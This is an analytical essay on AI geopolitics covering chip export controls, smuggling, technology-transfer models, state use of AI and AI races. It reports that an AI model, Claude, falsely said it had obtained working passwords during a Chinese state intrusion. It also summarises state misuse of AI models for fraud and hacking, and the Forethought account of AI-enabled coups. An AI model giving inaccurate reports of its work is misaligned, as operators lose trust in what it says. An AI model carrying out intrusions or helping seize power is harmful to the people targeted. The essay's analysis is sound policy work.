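A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese firms have trained models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand. American rules did not clearly forbid this, because they covered exports, and a Chinese firm that rents chips from a Malaysian company does not import any. Since November 2023 the rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, and officials reaffirmed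 that requirement in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

Renting compute gives the customer less control than buying chips does, because the provider can cut off access at any time. A small state that rents compute is in much the same position as one that relies on a foreign seller for aircraft parts.

### Smuggling through third countries

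In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said that the owner and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

The total trade is probably far larger than the cases that reach court. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, and outsiders cannot check most of the private sources behind the estimate.

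They also use public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap comes from record-keeping rather than smuggling. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

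The price per server is better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and close to the price of one with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. They believe even more chips reach China through the United States, but only paying subscribers can see the details. Large-scale smuggling is very likely given the public figures, but they don't establish how many chips were involved.

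Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts remarks like this with Huang's testimony to Congress in December 2026. By then American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, of passing some of them to China. Megaspeed says it obeys all export laws.

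Smuggling on this scale takes money, front companies and buyers with data centres ready, and China has plenty of all three. A weak state could not do the same, but it would need only three servers to run one copy of K3, and a shipment that small would be very hard to catch.

### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule against renting advanced chips as well as smuggling them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

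"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Regulators count linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across connected sites. But 760 H200s could run about 30 copies of K3 in the earlier example. The arms-embargo group also includes Libya, Somalia and North Korea, and none of them needs close to 760 chips to use an open-weight model. The rule is far better at restricting the training of large models than at stopping a small state from running one.

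The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports, and online shops and social media companies can still rent compute for their recommendation systems. The second exemption looks hard to police, since the same chips can also train language models.

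Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. The rule seems to have had effects quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering further bills on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and on tracking chips after sale, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

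The new rule is looser than the previous one in one respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and has now removed the control on weights. American policy therefore relies even more on controlling chips.

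### When withholding technology pays

Selling technology earns money, and a richer customer can buy more. But a rival may use what it buys to arm itself. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a "guns-versus-butter" model to work out when the leading country should refuse to sell.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower, with the same amount of labour. The leader's technology, *α*₁, is better than the follower's, *α*₂, so it can produce more from that labour. Each country divides what it can produce between guns, *G*, and butter, *X*, which stands for everything people consume:

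*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* − *Gᵢ*.

With probability *σ* there is peace, and each country keeps its own butter. Otherwise there is a conflict, and the countries divide all the butter in proportion to their guns. Country *i* therefore expects to end up with

*σXᵢ* + (1 − *σ*) × *Gᵢ*/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) × (*X*₁ + *X*₂).

Before either country arms, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the follower decides whether to accept. The follower always wants it, so whether the transfer happens depends on the leader. If peace were certain, neither country would arm and the leader would have no reason to refuse.

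When conflict is possible, a follower that is far enough behind puts everything it has into guns. It can gain more by fighting over the leader's butter than by making a little of its own. This happens when

*α*₂ < *α*₁(1 − *σ*)/(3 + *σ*).

If conflict is certain (*σ* = 0), better technology only gives the follower more guns until it reaches a third of the leader's level. Beyond that point, the follower also makes butter, some of which the leader can expect to capture in a conflict.

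For example, suppose the leader's technology is 100 and conflict is certain. The leader ends up with about 64 units of butter if the follower's technology is 5, only 33 units if it is 33, and 50 units if the follower has caught up completely. The leader should therefore refuse to share with a follower at 5, because sharing everything would reduce its butter from 64 to 50, but it would gain by sharing everything with a follower at 33.

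| Chance of peace | How close the follower can get to the leader's technology | The leader refuses if the follower starts below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 12.5 per cent of the leader's level |
| None | 60 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| None | 33 per cent or less | Any level |
| Even | 100 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Even | 60 per cent | About 8 per cent |

*Calculated from the formulas of Camacho and colleagues, for two countries with equal labour.*

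A higher chance of peace makes the leader more willing to share, because each side then has less reason to build guns. A follower's poor ability to absorb technology makes the leader less willing, because in the model such a follower becomes a more dangerous fighter but never produces enough butter to make the transfer worthwhile for the leader. Countries that are both far behind and bad at absorbing technology can therefore get stuck, because nobody with better technology wants to share it with them.

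### Does the model fit China?

The model supports withholding technology from a small, hostile and badly run state. If the chance of peace is 50% or less, the leading country never shares technology with a country that has less than a seventh as much labour, no matter how small the technological gap. For comparison, North Korea's population is about a thirteenth of America's.

The model is a much worse guide to China, the main target of American chip controls. China is probably above most of the thresholds in the table, and it has about four times the population of the United States. Camacho and colleagues show that a leader always shares its technology with a follower that has more than three times the leader's labour and can use the technology perfectly, which is almost the opposite of American policy.

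This is partly because the leader in the model gains from a rival's growth by capturing the rival's output in a conflict. The model has no trade, so the leader earns nothing from selling chips, and it covers only one period, so the leader can't lose its lead later. Two variants fit China better. In one, the technology improves only the follower's weapons, and the leader always loses by sharing it. In the other, extra effort on civilian production brings sharply diminishing returns, and any improvement in the follower's technology can hurt the leader. American controls make more sense in this framework if officials think of AI mostly as a military technology.

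The model also assumes that the leader can refuse, which is roughly true of chips but not of open-weight models.

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors in one country filed in another between 1995 and 2018. They treated these patents as a sign of technology moving between the two countries, and sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. They classed countries in the top half of the world for patents as leaders and the rest as followers, and used a follower's own patents to measure its capacity to absorb technology.

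The results matched the model's predictions. When sanctions were in place between a leader and a follower, doubling the gap in patents was associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents flowing to the follower. Doubling the follower's own patents was associated with about 17 per cent more. Sanctions by themselves had no clear effect.

But inventors usually file patents abroad to protect sales there, so a low number may just mean that the country is a poor market. Patents are also public, and companies, not governments, choose whether to file them. When Camacho and colleagues compared only the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter, the effect of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically clear. The test is therefore least informative about the weakest states, where the model's case for withholding technology is strongest.

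### Do the controls slow China?

High black-market prices are one sign that chips are scarce in China. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips there had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. Nvidia had also set a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips abroad, even before the new American rule. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When demand for K3 surged in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers, according to the Chinese newspaper report on the launch. A shortage of chips to serve the model would explain this, though Moonshot may have had other reasons.

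None of this shows how much further China would have got with unlimited chips. Chinese models have stayed an average of seven months behind American ones during the controls, so the controls have not stopped China from following closely, though they may have kept it from catching up. The controls have also leaked so badly that their record is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. The evidence best fits the view that the chip shortage has limited how many users Chinese companies can serve, and how many experiments they can run, more than the quality of their best models.

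Critics of the controls reply that refusing to sell chips encourages China to make its own. For years Nvidia argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s suggests that Chinese officials took the risk of dependence seriously, since they were willing to leave their own companies short of compute to protect a domestic industry. But it also weakens Nvidia's case, because the United States cannot keep China dependent by selling chips that Beijing won't let in.

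Making competitive chips may take China a long time, as making good fighter engines did. Its chip makers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The controls probably sped up Chinese investment in chips, but China had made self-sufficiency a national goal well before 2022 and would very likely have pursued it without them.

Controls may also push Chinese companies towards distillation, which saves compute and so becomes more attractive as chips get scarcer. The effect seems real but probably modest, since distillation would save money even if chips were plentiful.

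### China's own controls

China, like the United States, could now withhold AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

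Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights the following month, so the draft list has not ended open releases.

The exemption for public technology is mostly an acknowledgement that the government could not get it back. But for future models, even a simplified licence would let officials delay or refuse a release. They have reasons not to. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies, and most weakly governed states pose no military threat to China, so under the model of Camacho and colleagues, Beijing has little reason to deny those states access. That could change if a model were good enough at hacking to be used against China, or if Chinese officials decided that free releases were helping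 American competitors.

China is a much less useful alternative supplier of chips than of models, because its companies want more compute than they can get at home. A government that the United States refuses to supply can currently get a model from China, but it may still have to smuggle or rent the chips to run it.

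## What weakly governed states can do with the AI they obtain

Libya bought centrifuges but left much of the equipment unused because it had too few people who could make it work. A government that downloads an AI model could also struggle to use it, since AI needs electricity, data, skilled users and organisations that act on its output. But AI may supply some of the expertise that weak states lack, because it can write software, translate and explain unfamiliar subjects.

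### Why spreading a technology is harder than owning it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the best-known version of the first view, most fully in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has many uses across industries, and brings its full benefits only after other things change to suit it. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

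This takes many ordinary engineers, and a few brilliant researchers cannot replace them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to armed forces by comparing how Britain and Russia adopted electricity before the First World War. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to the Russian Mine School in 1877 to learn about them.

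But Russia had few groups like the mine specialists, and it had no leading electrical companies. When war cut off imports, Russian industry could not make the missing parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages. Germany captured about 100,000 men in the battle.

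Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so general backwardness might explain all this. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This test is useful but not decisive, because those submarines relied on German engines, and the defeat at Tannenberg owed a good deal to Russian generals who failed to coordinate. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case can't establish the theory.

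The Russian example explains how a generally weak state can still run one strong programme, as North Korea does with nuclear weapons. A small, protected group can master mines, submarines or a bomb, but it cannot give every regiment a working telephone and someone who knows how to use it. If AI resembles electricity, weak states should do well in a few narrow uses and badly in everything that depends on the rest of the country.

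Ding and Dafoe also predicted in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That forecast rests on one historical analogy, and AI has since improved much faster than most people expected. They would answer that armies can be slow to adopt a technology even when it improves quickly. The US Navy needed about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains disliked taking orders from the shore.

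### Who uses AI now

Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own products to estimate what share of working-age people use AI. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimates, gives a global figure of 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026.

| Group | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
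| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |

*Share of the working-age population using AI. Microsoft's estimates.*

The first-quarter figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. However, the South's rate of use grew slightly faster in proportional terms, and the North's rate is still about 1.8 times the South's.

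"Global North" and "Global South" are loose names for richer and poorer countries, and their averages hide how little AI is used in the poorest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found in 2025 that the gap in AI use widens sharply among countries with less than $20,000 of output per person, and that fewer than one in ten people use AI in some of the least developed countries. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. 邱 (2026), in *AI也有貧富差距？*, reports that a Google study found the same pattern in use per person.

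Wealth is a much better guide than accountability to how widely a country's people use generative AI. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, had the highest rate in the world in the first quarter, at 70.1 per cent of working-age adults. The figures are least reliable for some of the governments most relevant to the argument, since Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

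These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't show how extensively it is used, just as the arms data don't distinguish one squadron from a whole air force. Figures for companies come a little closer. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, reports that about 23 per cent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, which is about a thirtieth of the world average per person. About 900 million people there are offline.

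The World Bank concludes that access to the technology is no longer the main bottleneck, and that infrastructure, organised data, skills, management and institutions now matter more. This conclusion is close to Ding's view and is good evidence about whole economies, but a security service with its own generator and satellite link can use AI whether or not the other 900 million people are online.

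### When AI replaces the missing experts

North Korea provides the best evidence for the opposite view. Its government earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. Two months later Anthropic reported that some of them were using its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do the work.

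According to Anthropic, these workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the regime could place. It says people who could not write basic code or professional English were now getting and keeping jobs at large technology companies. If Anthropic is right, AI removed that limit on the scheme. The company could see what the workers typed, but it could not test how well they would have managed without AI.

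The scheme still needed people for tasks that Claude could not do. Accomplices in the United States kept the employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers seemed to be in the country. Others supplied stolen identities and moved the money. North Korea had built that organisation before it had useful AI, and a state without such an organisation would have gained little from the same model.

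A simple calculation shows why both views can be right. Suppose a project has *k* steps, the organisation has a probability *p* of getting each one right, and AI makes *m* of them certain. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then

*p*^(*k* − *m*).

If a project required ten steps to succeed and an organisation had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts without AI. If AI reliably completed seven of the steps, the chance would rise to one in eight, but the project would still usually fail because of the three steps that AI could not do. If AI completed all ten, the quality of the organisation would no longer affect the result.

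Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a state must still do after it obtains the technology. Libya's nuclear programme would still have needed a steady electricity supply, machine shops and staff who came to work. A state that uses AI to submit fraudulent job applications needs hardly anything else.

### Cyber operations

Hacking suits a small unit better than almost any other use of AI, because the work consists of reading and writing code. The broadest evidence on how governments use AI for hacking comes from Google, which described in January 2025 how state-backed groups had used its Gemini models. Iranian groups used them most, mainly to research targets, study known software flaws and write deceptive messages. North Korean groups did similar work and also drafted job applications. Russian groups used Gemini very little. Google judged that the groups were working faster but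 had not gained new abilities.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described Russian malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which wrote the commands for collecting information from the infected computer. Google attributed the malware to a group tied to Russian military intelligence and said it was the first it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The commands were simple enough that the hackers could have written them beforehand, so the AI contributed little skill. But the case shows that a state can use another country's published model in an attack.

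Google also described an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a piece of malware and pasted in the address of its own control server and an encryption key. AI had made the hackers more productive, but they were still careless, and the details they exposed helped Google disrupt their operations.

In February 2026 Google reported that a North Korean group known for posing as recruiters had used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including particular jobs and their salaries. Google had still not seen state groups achieve a breakthrough.

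The most automated case from this period came from China, whose government has far more capacity than those of weakly governed states. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and approved the important steps. They also had to check its results, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

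These reports probably understate what states can do now. Most of the cases involve models from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. The companies also see only their own customers, so they would miss a government that ran an open-weight model on its own servers. Even among their customers, they are more likely to catch clumsy users than careful ones.

A small competent unit is enough for cyber operations. North Korea had one before AI arrived. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A government with no such unit might now be able to create one around an AI model. That is still a forecast, though it looks more plausible than it did a year ago. Weak states will also find it harder to defend themselves, because defence means keeping thousands of ordinary computers up to date.

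### Surveillance and repression

A government that wanted to watch its critics used to need many loyal people. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, for a population of around 16 million. AI can do part of that work. At 5,000 tokens a second, the three-server installation from the earlier example could produce 432 million tokens a day. If sorting one message took 100 tokens, the installation could sort more than four million messages a day.

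*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that poorer countries are especially exposed to the use of AI for repression. Many have recent histories of dictatorship, and many lack data-protection laws or do not enforce them. Civil society groups that might object are often short of money or under government influence. An autocrat may also prefer AI to human agents because it is less likely to refuse an order out of conscience. For this purpose, AI is more useful to a government whose institutions are too weak to hold it to account.

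The evidence that governments already use AI for surveillance is much stronger than the evidence for how they might use it in the future. Abungu and colleagues cite automated monitoring in China and Kazakhstan and note that facial recognition and social-media monitoring have spread to many countries, including democracies. They also forecast AI agents that would track dissidents indefinitely, send each one tailored threats and make a regime permanent.

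A government with low capacity can also hire help. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. In Uganda, the technicians reportedly got into an opposition politician's messages after the security service's own team had failed. A capable AI model might let a government do this kind of work without foreign technicians.

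A small unit can follow a few hundred journalists and opposition politicians if the telephone companies hand over the data. To watch a whole population, the state needs working cameras, a register that links faces to names, and police who respond. China has these, while Mali's government does not control all its territory. But a ruler who fears an uprising mostly needs to watch the capital, and AI would add to the protection that imported arms already give.

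### Weapons

AI can improve a single weapon without changing the army around it. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. It carried a small Nvidia computer of the kind sold for commercial robots. A small team of engineers can add such a computer to a drone. But Russia also had factories to build the drones and soldiers with years of practice using them. The agency's description does not show how often the V2U chose the right target.

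States without engineers would have to buy AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues expect them to use the same sources they use for other weapons now: foreign patrons, smugglers and makers of commercial drones. They point to Sudan, where Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have all been accused of arming the warring sides. The prediction is plausible because conventional drones already travel by these routes. Rebels could get AI weapons the same way, so a weak government may not gain much from having them.

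Abungu and colleagues also warn that AI could guide people without expert knowledge through making a biological weapon. If so, a small group might be enough, and a weak state would have a threshold weapon at low cost. No public evidence shows that any state has used AI this way. How much laboratory skill the work would still require is disputed, and a lack of this kind of tacit knowledge stopped other programmes.

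Ding and Dafoe think it matters most to spread AI through supply, maintenance, intelligence and command, which no small unit can do. An army whose officers sell its fuel and collect pay for invented soldiers will enter false records into any software it installs. AI might help an honest general find the fraud, but other officers would have good reason to keep the system from working.

### Economic growth

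Economic growth needs the most organisation, because it depends on what millions of people do. Better advice on crops helps only farmers who can buy seed and get their harvest to market. The World Bank is nevertheless fairly hopeful in its World Development Report of 2026. The Bank recommends "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks that work with little bandwidth, and says they already help farmers, teachers and health workers in poor countries.

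In *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, Roy writes that the Bank attaches conditions, including electricity, internet access, skills and strong institutions. Roy also reports the Bank's estimate that the share of jobs exposed to automation by generative AI is more than three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. Poorer countries would therefore lose fewer jobs directly, but they also have less office work for AI to speed up.

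Abungu and colleagues fear a larger loss from rich countries automating the call-centre and factory work they now send abroad. This is also a forecast, but if it came true, AI would widen the economic gap between countries even while spreading to all of them, much as incomes diverged in the twentieth century while machines were reaching poor countries faster than before.

More optimistically, AI could do the work of the engineers and managers that a country lacks, across its whole economy. In the growth model, that would raise *c*, the follower's rate of learning. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a country with low state capacity. So far, AI use has closely followed income, which suggests that AI is mostly adding to the advantages countries already had, though a few years of data are not enough to be sure.

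### Building new frontier models

The team that builds a frontier model can be small compared with an army or a civil service, with perhaps a few hundred researchers. But it needs an enormous supply of chips and electricity, and people who could earn very high salaries elsewhere. North Korea's approach to building the bomb would suit frontier AI poorly, because the government could not readily import enough chips and the frontier moves too fast for a programme that takes decades.

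The Gulf states are the most likely exceptions among autocracies outside China. The World Bank places Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the top 25 countries for AI development and computing capacity. They can buy chips and hire foreign researchers, and they are run well enough to keep a data centre supplied with power. Rediff's *World Bank* (2026) reports that the Bank advises most developing countries to adapt existing tools and not to concentrate on frontier models immediately. A small competent unit in a weak state can adapt a published model to local languages or police work, but it cannot produce the next model.

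### Would AI-enabled coups come first in poor countries?

Some writers on AI governance argue that the first seizures of power that rely on AI will happen in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. Such countries may come to run their economies, public services and armed forces on foreign models that they cannot inspect or replace. The supplier's rules and the laws of its home country mainly protect people in that country. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but it did not insist on the same protection for foreigners.

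A foreign government or company could then help a local faction take power in return for minerals, military bases or votes at the United Nations. The usual precedent is Guatemala, where the United Fruit Company lobbied for the American-backed coup of 1954. On this account, poor countries would be a testing ground, and methods that worked there would later spread to the countries that make the models.

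This is a forecast, and no documented coup has depended on AI. The foreign interference it describes has many precedents, but outsiders in those cases did not need AI. Officers in Mali, Guinea, Niger and Gabon have taken power since 2020 by ordinary means. Coups are already more common in poor countries, so even if the first coup involving AI happened in one, that would be weak evidence that dependence on foreign models caused it.

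The main account of how AI could make coups easier also fits rich countries better than weakly governed ones. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs. A leader with sole control of very capable AI might have it develop autonomous weapons in secret or hack into robots that the army already uses. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a fraction of the armed forces might be enough. But an army that relies on soldiers with rifles has few robots to take over, so a plotter would still have to persuade the soldiers.

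Open-weight models complicate the argument further, because a government that runs one on its own servers does not depend on a foreign company's consent.

In a poor autocracy, AI seems more likely to help the current ruler stay in power than to help a newcomer take over. The ruler already controls the police, the telephone network and the money for servers, and can use AI to watch army officers as well as the public. Watching officers would matter because the army is the one threat that imported arms do not reduce. Outsiders would have trouble detecting AI's effect, because it would consist largely of coups and protests that never took place.

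## How copying and theft change the case for racing to powerful AI

A follower's gap in ability is the progress the leader makes during the follower's lag:

gap = rate of progress × lag.

Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A follower four months behind should therefore trail by

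14 × 4/12 ≈ 5 points.

Before then, the best scores rose by only 6 points a year, so the same lag would have meant a gap of 2 points.

Epoch estimated that the gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was eight points, not five. Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts count it in different ways. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about 151 in April 2026. The first American model to score that high, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out less than five months earlier. But GLM-5.1 was also the first Chinese model to match GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Both counts are correct, because scores rise in jumps and Gemini 3 Pro had jumped well past 151. At the trend rate, a gap of eight points implies a lag of about seven months, which was also Epoch's average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, so four months is probably too short.

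The gap also depends on who released a model most recently. GPT-5.5 Pro put OpenAI almost 11 points ahead of the best Chinese model in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max cut the American lead to 8 points in May, and Kimi K3 cut it to about 5 in July.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Developers already use AI to help build AI, and some people expect this to make progress several times faster. The effect on the gap would depend on how the lag changes.

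| Rate of progress | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4 months | 5 points |
| 70 points a year | 4 months | 23 points |
| 70 points a year | 7 months | 41 points |
| 70 points a year | 24 days | 5 points |

If progress became five times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the follower would be 23 points behind, or 20 months of progress at the present rate. If the lag also shrank fivefold, to 24 days, the gap in points would not grow.

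Much of the debate about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world is about whether copying would speed up along with research. Those who think one country could do it point out that people leak secrets, recruit spies and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and a rival that needed a few months to understand a new product would have copied something obsolete. Others reply that the rival would have AI to help it copy, and would start with clues that the inventor never had. The leader would also want to sell abroad and would need foreign suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a share of the gains or wait and deal with the second-best AI company.

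Suppose a follower repeats the leader's steps four months later without copying anything. Its research also speeds up four months after the leader's, once its own models are good enough to do the research. The lag stays at four months, and the gap grows to 23 points. For the lag to shrink, the follower has to learn more from the leader each month than it did before.

Experience so far suggests that followers will struggle to shorten their lag as much as progress speeds up. The pace of progress more than doubled in late 2024, but the lag did not halve. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after about four months, while Chinese companies took eight months to match GPT-5. That speed-up came from a training method that other companies could imitate. If the next one comes from a model that its developer keeps in-house, followers will have less to copy. The lag will probably shrink by less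 than progress speeds up, so the gap in capability will widen, though perhaps not fivefold. This forecast is uncertain because it relies on one earlier speed-up and because a single theft could change the outcome.

### What one theft of weights does

A thief who copies the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once, whether it was 5 points or 23. After that,

gap = (leader's rate − thief's rate) × time since the theft.

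If the leader gains 70 points a year and the thief has no researchers, the gap is back to 23 points four months after a theft. A thief whose research runs at half the leader's speed would take eight months to fall that far behind. A country whose spies could steal the leader's latest model every two months would never be more than 12 points behind, even if it did no research. Faster progress therefore makes a theft more valuable on the day it happens but makes the stolen model go out of date sooner.

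A stolen model could do AI research for the thief, but only on the chips the thief has, so China would gain much more from it than a state with few chips and engineers.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that theft makes a huge lead unlikely. They put AI companies at the second or third of RAND's five security levels and doubt that the companies could quickly reach the fourth or fifth.

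### When racing pays

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country "races" if its AI policy aims mainly to get AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Racing probably leads to less testing and more accidents.

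Racing pays only if

*pV* > *qC*.

Here *p* is how much racing raises the chance of gaining a lead and keeping it long enough to use it, and *V* is the value of such a lead. *q* is how much haste raises the chance of a catastrophe, and *C* is the harm the catastrophe would do.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 and the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000. Racing adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and, if nobody steals the technology, 40 points to the chance of a lasting lead. The expected benefit, *pV*, is then 40 and the expected harm, *qC*, is 30, so racing is worthwhile. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival steals the weights and ends the lead before it has been of any use, *pV* falls to 20 and racing is no longer worthwhile. Even a 25 per cent chance of theft would lower *pV* to 30 and cancel the net benefit.

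Nobody knows the real values of the terms in the formula. If the harm from a catastrophe were 500 instead of 1,000, racing would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of theft. The formula still helps locate disagreements, because people who hold the main positions on racing mostly dispute different terms in it.

### Securing the lead and extending it

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that *V* is enormous because superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wants American laboratories to guard their secrets much better so that the lead lasts.

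Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how the United States might raise *p*. It says that American models are at least several months ahead, and that Chinese companies have stayed this close by getting around chip controls and distilling American models. If the United States stopped both, it might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At the present rate of progress, that would be 14 to 28 ECI points. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, so China could not easily replace what it lost.

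Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies would release models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate them. This is probably the best argument for the position. If it is right, a long lead lowers *q* as well as raising *p*, because a country that is two years ahead has time to stop and check its work.

The weak point is the estimate of 12 to 24 months. It depends on leaky chip controls and distillation explaining most of why China is so close, and nobody has measured how much either contributes. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad partly closes one of the loopholes that Anthropic described, but it is too recent for its effects to show in Chinese models. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

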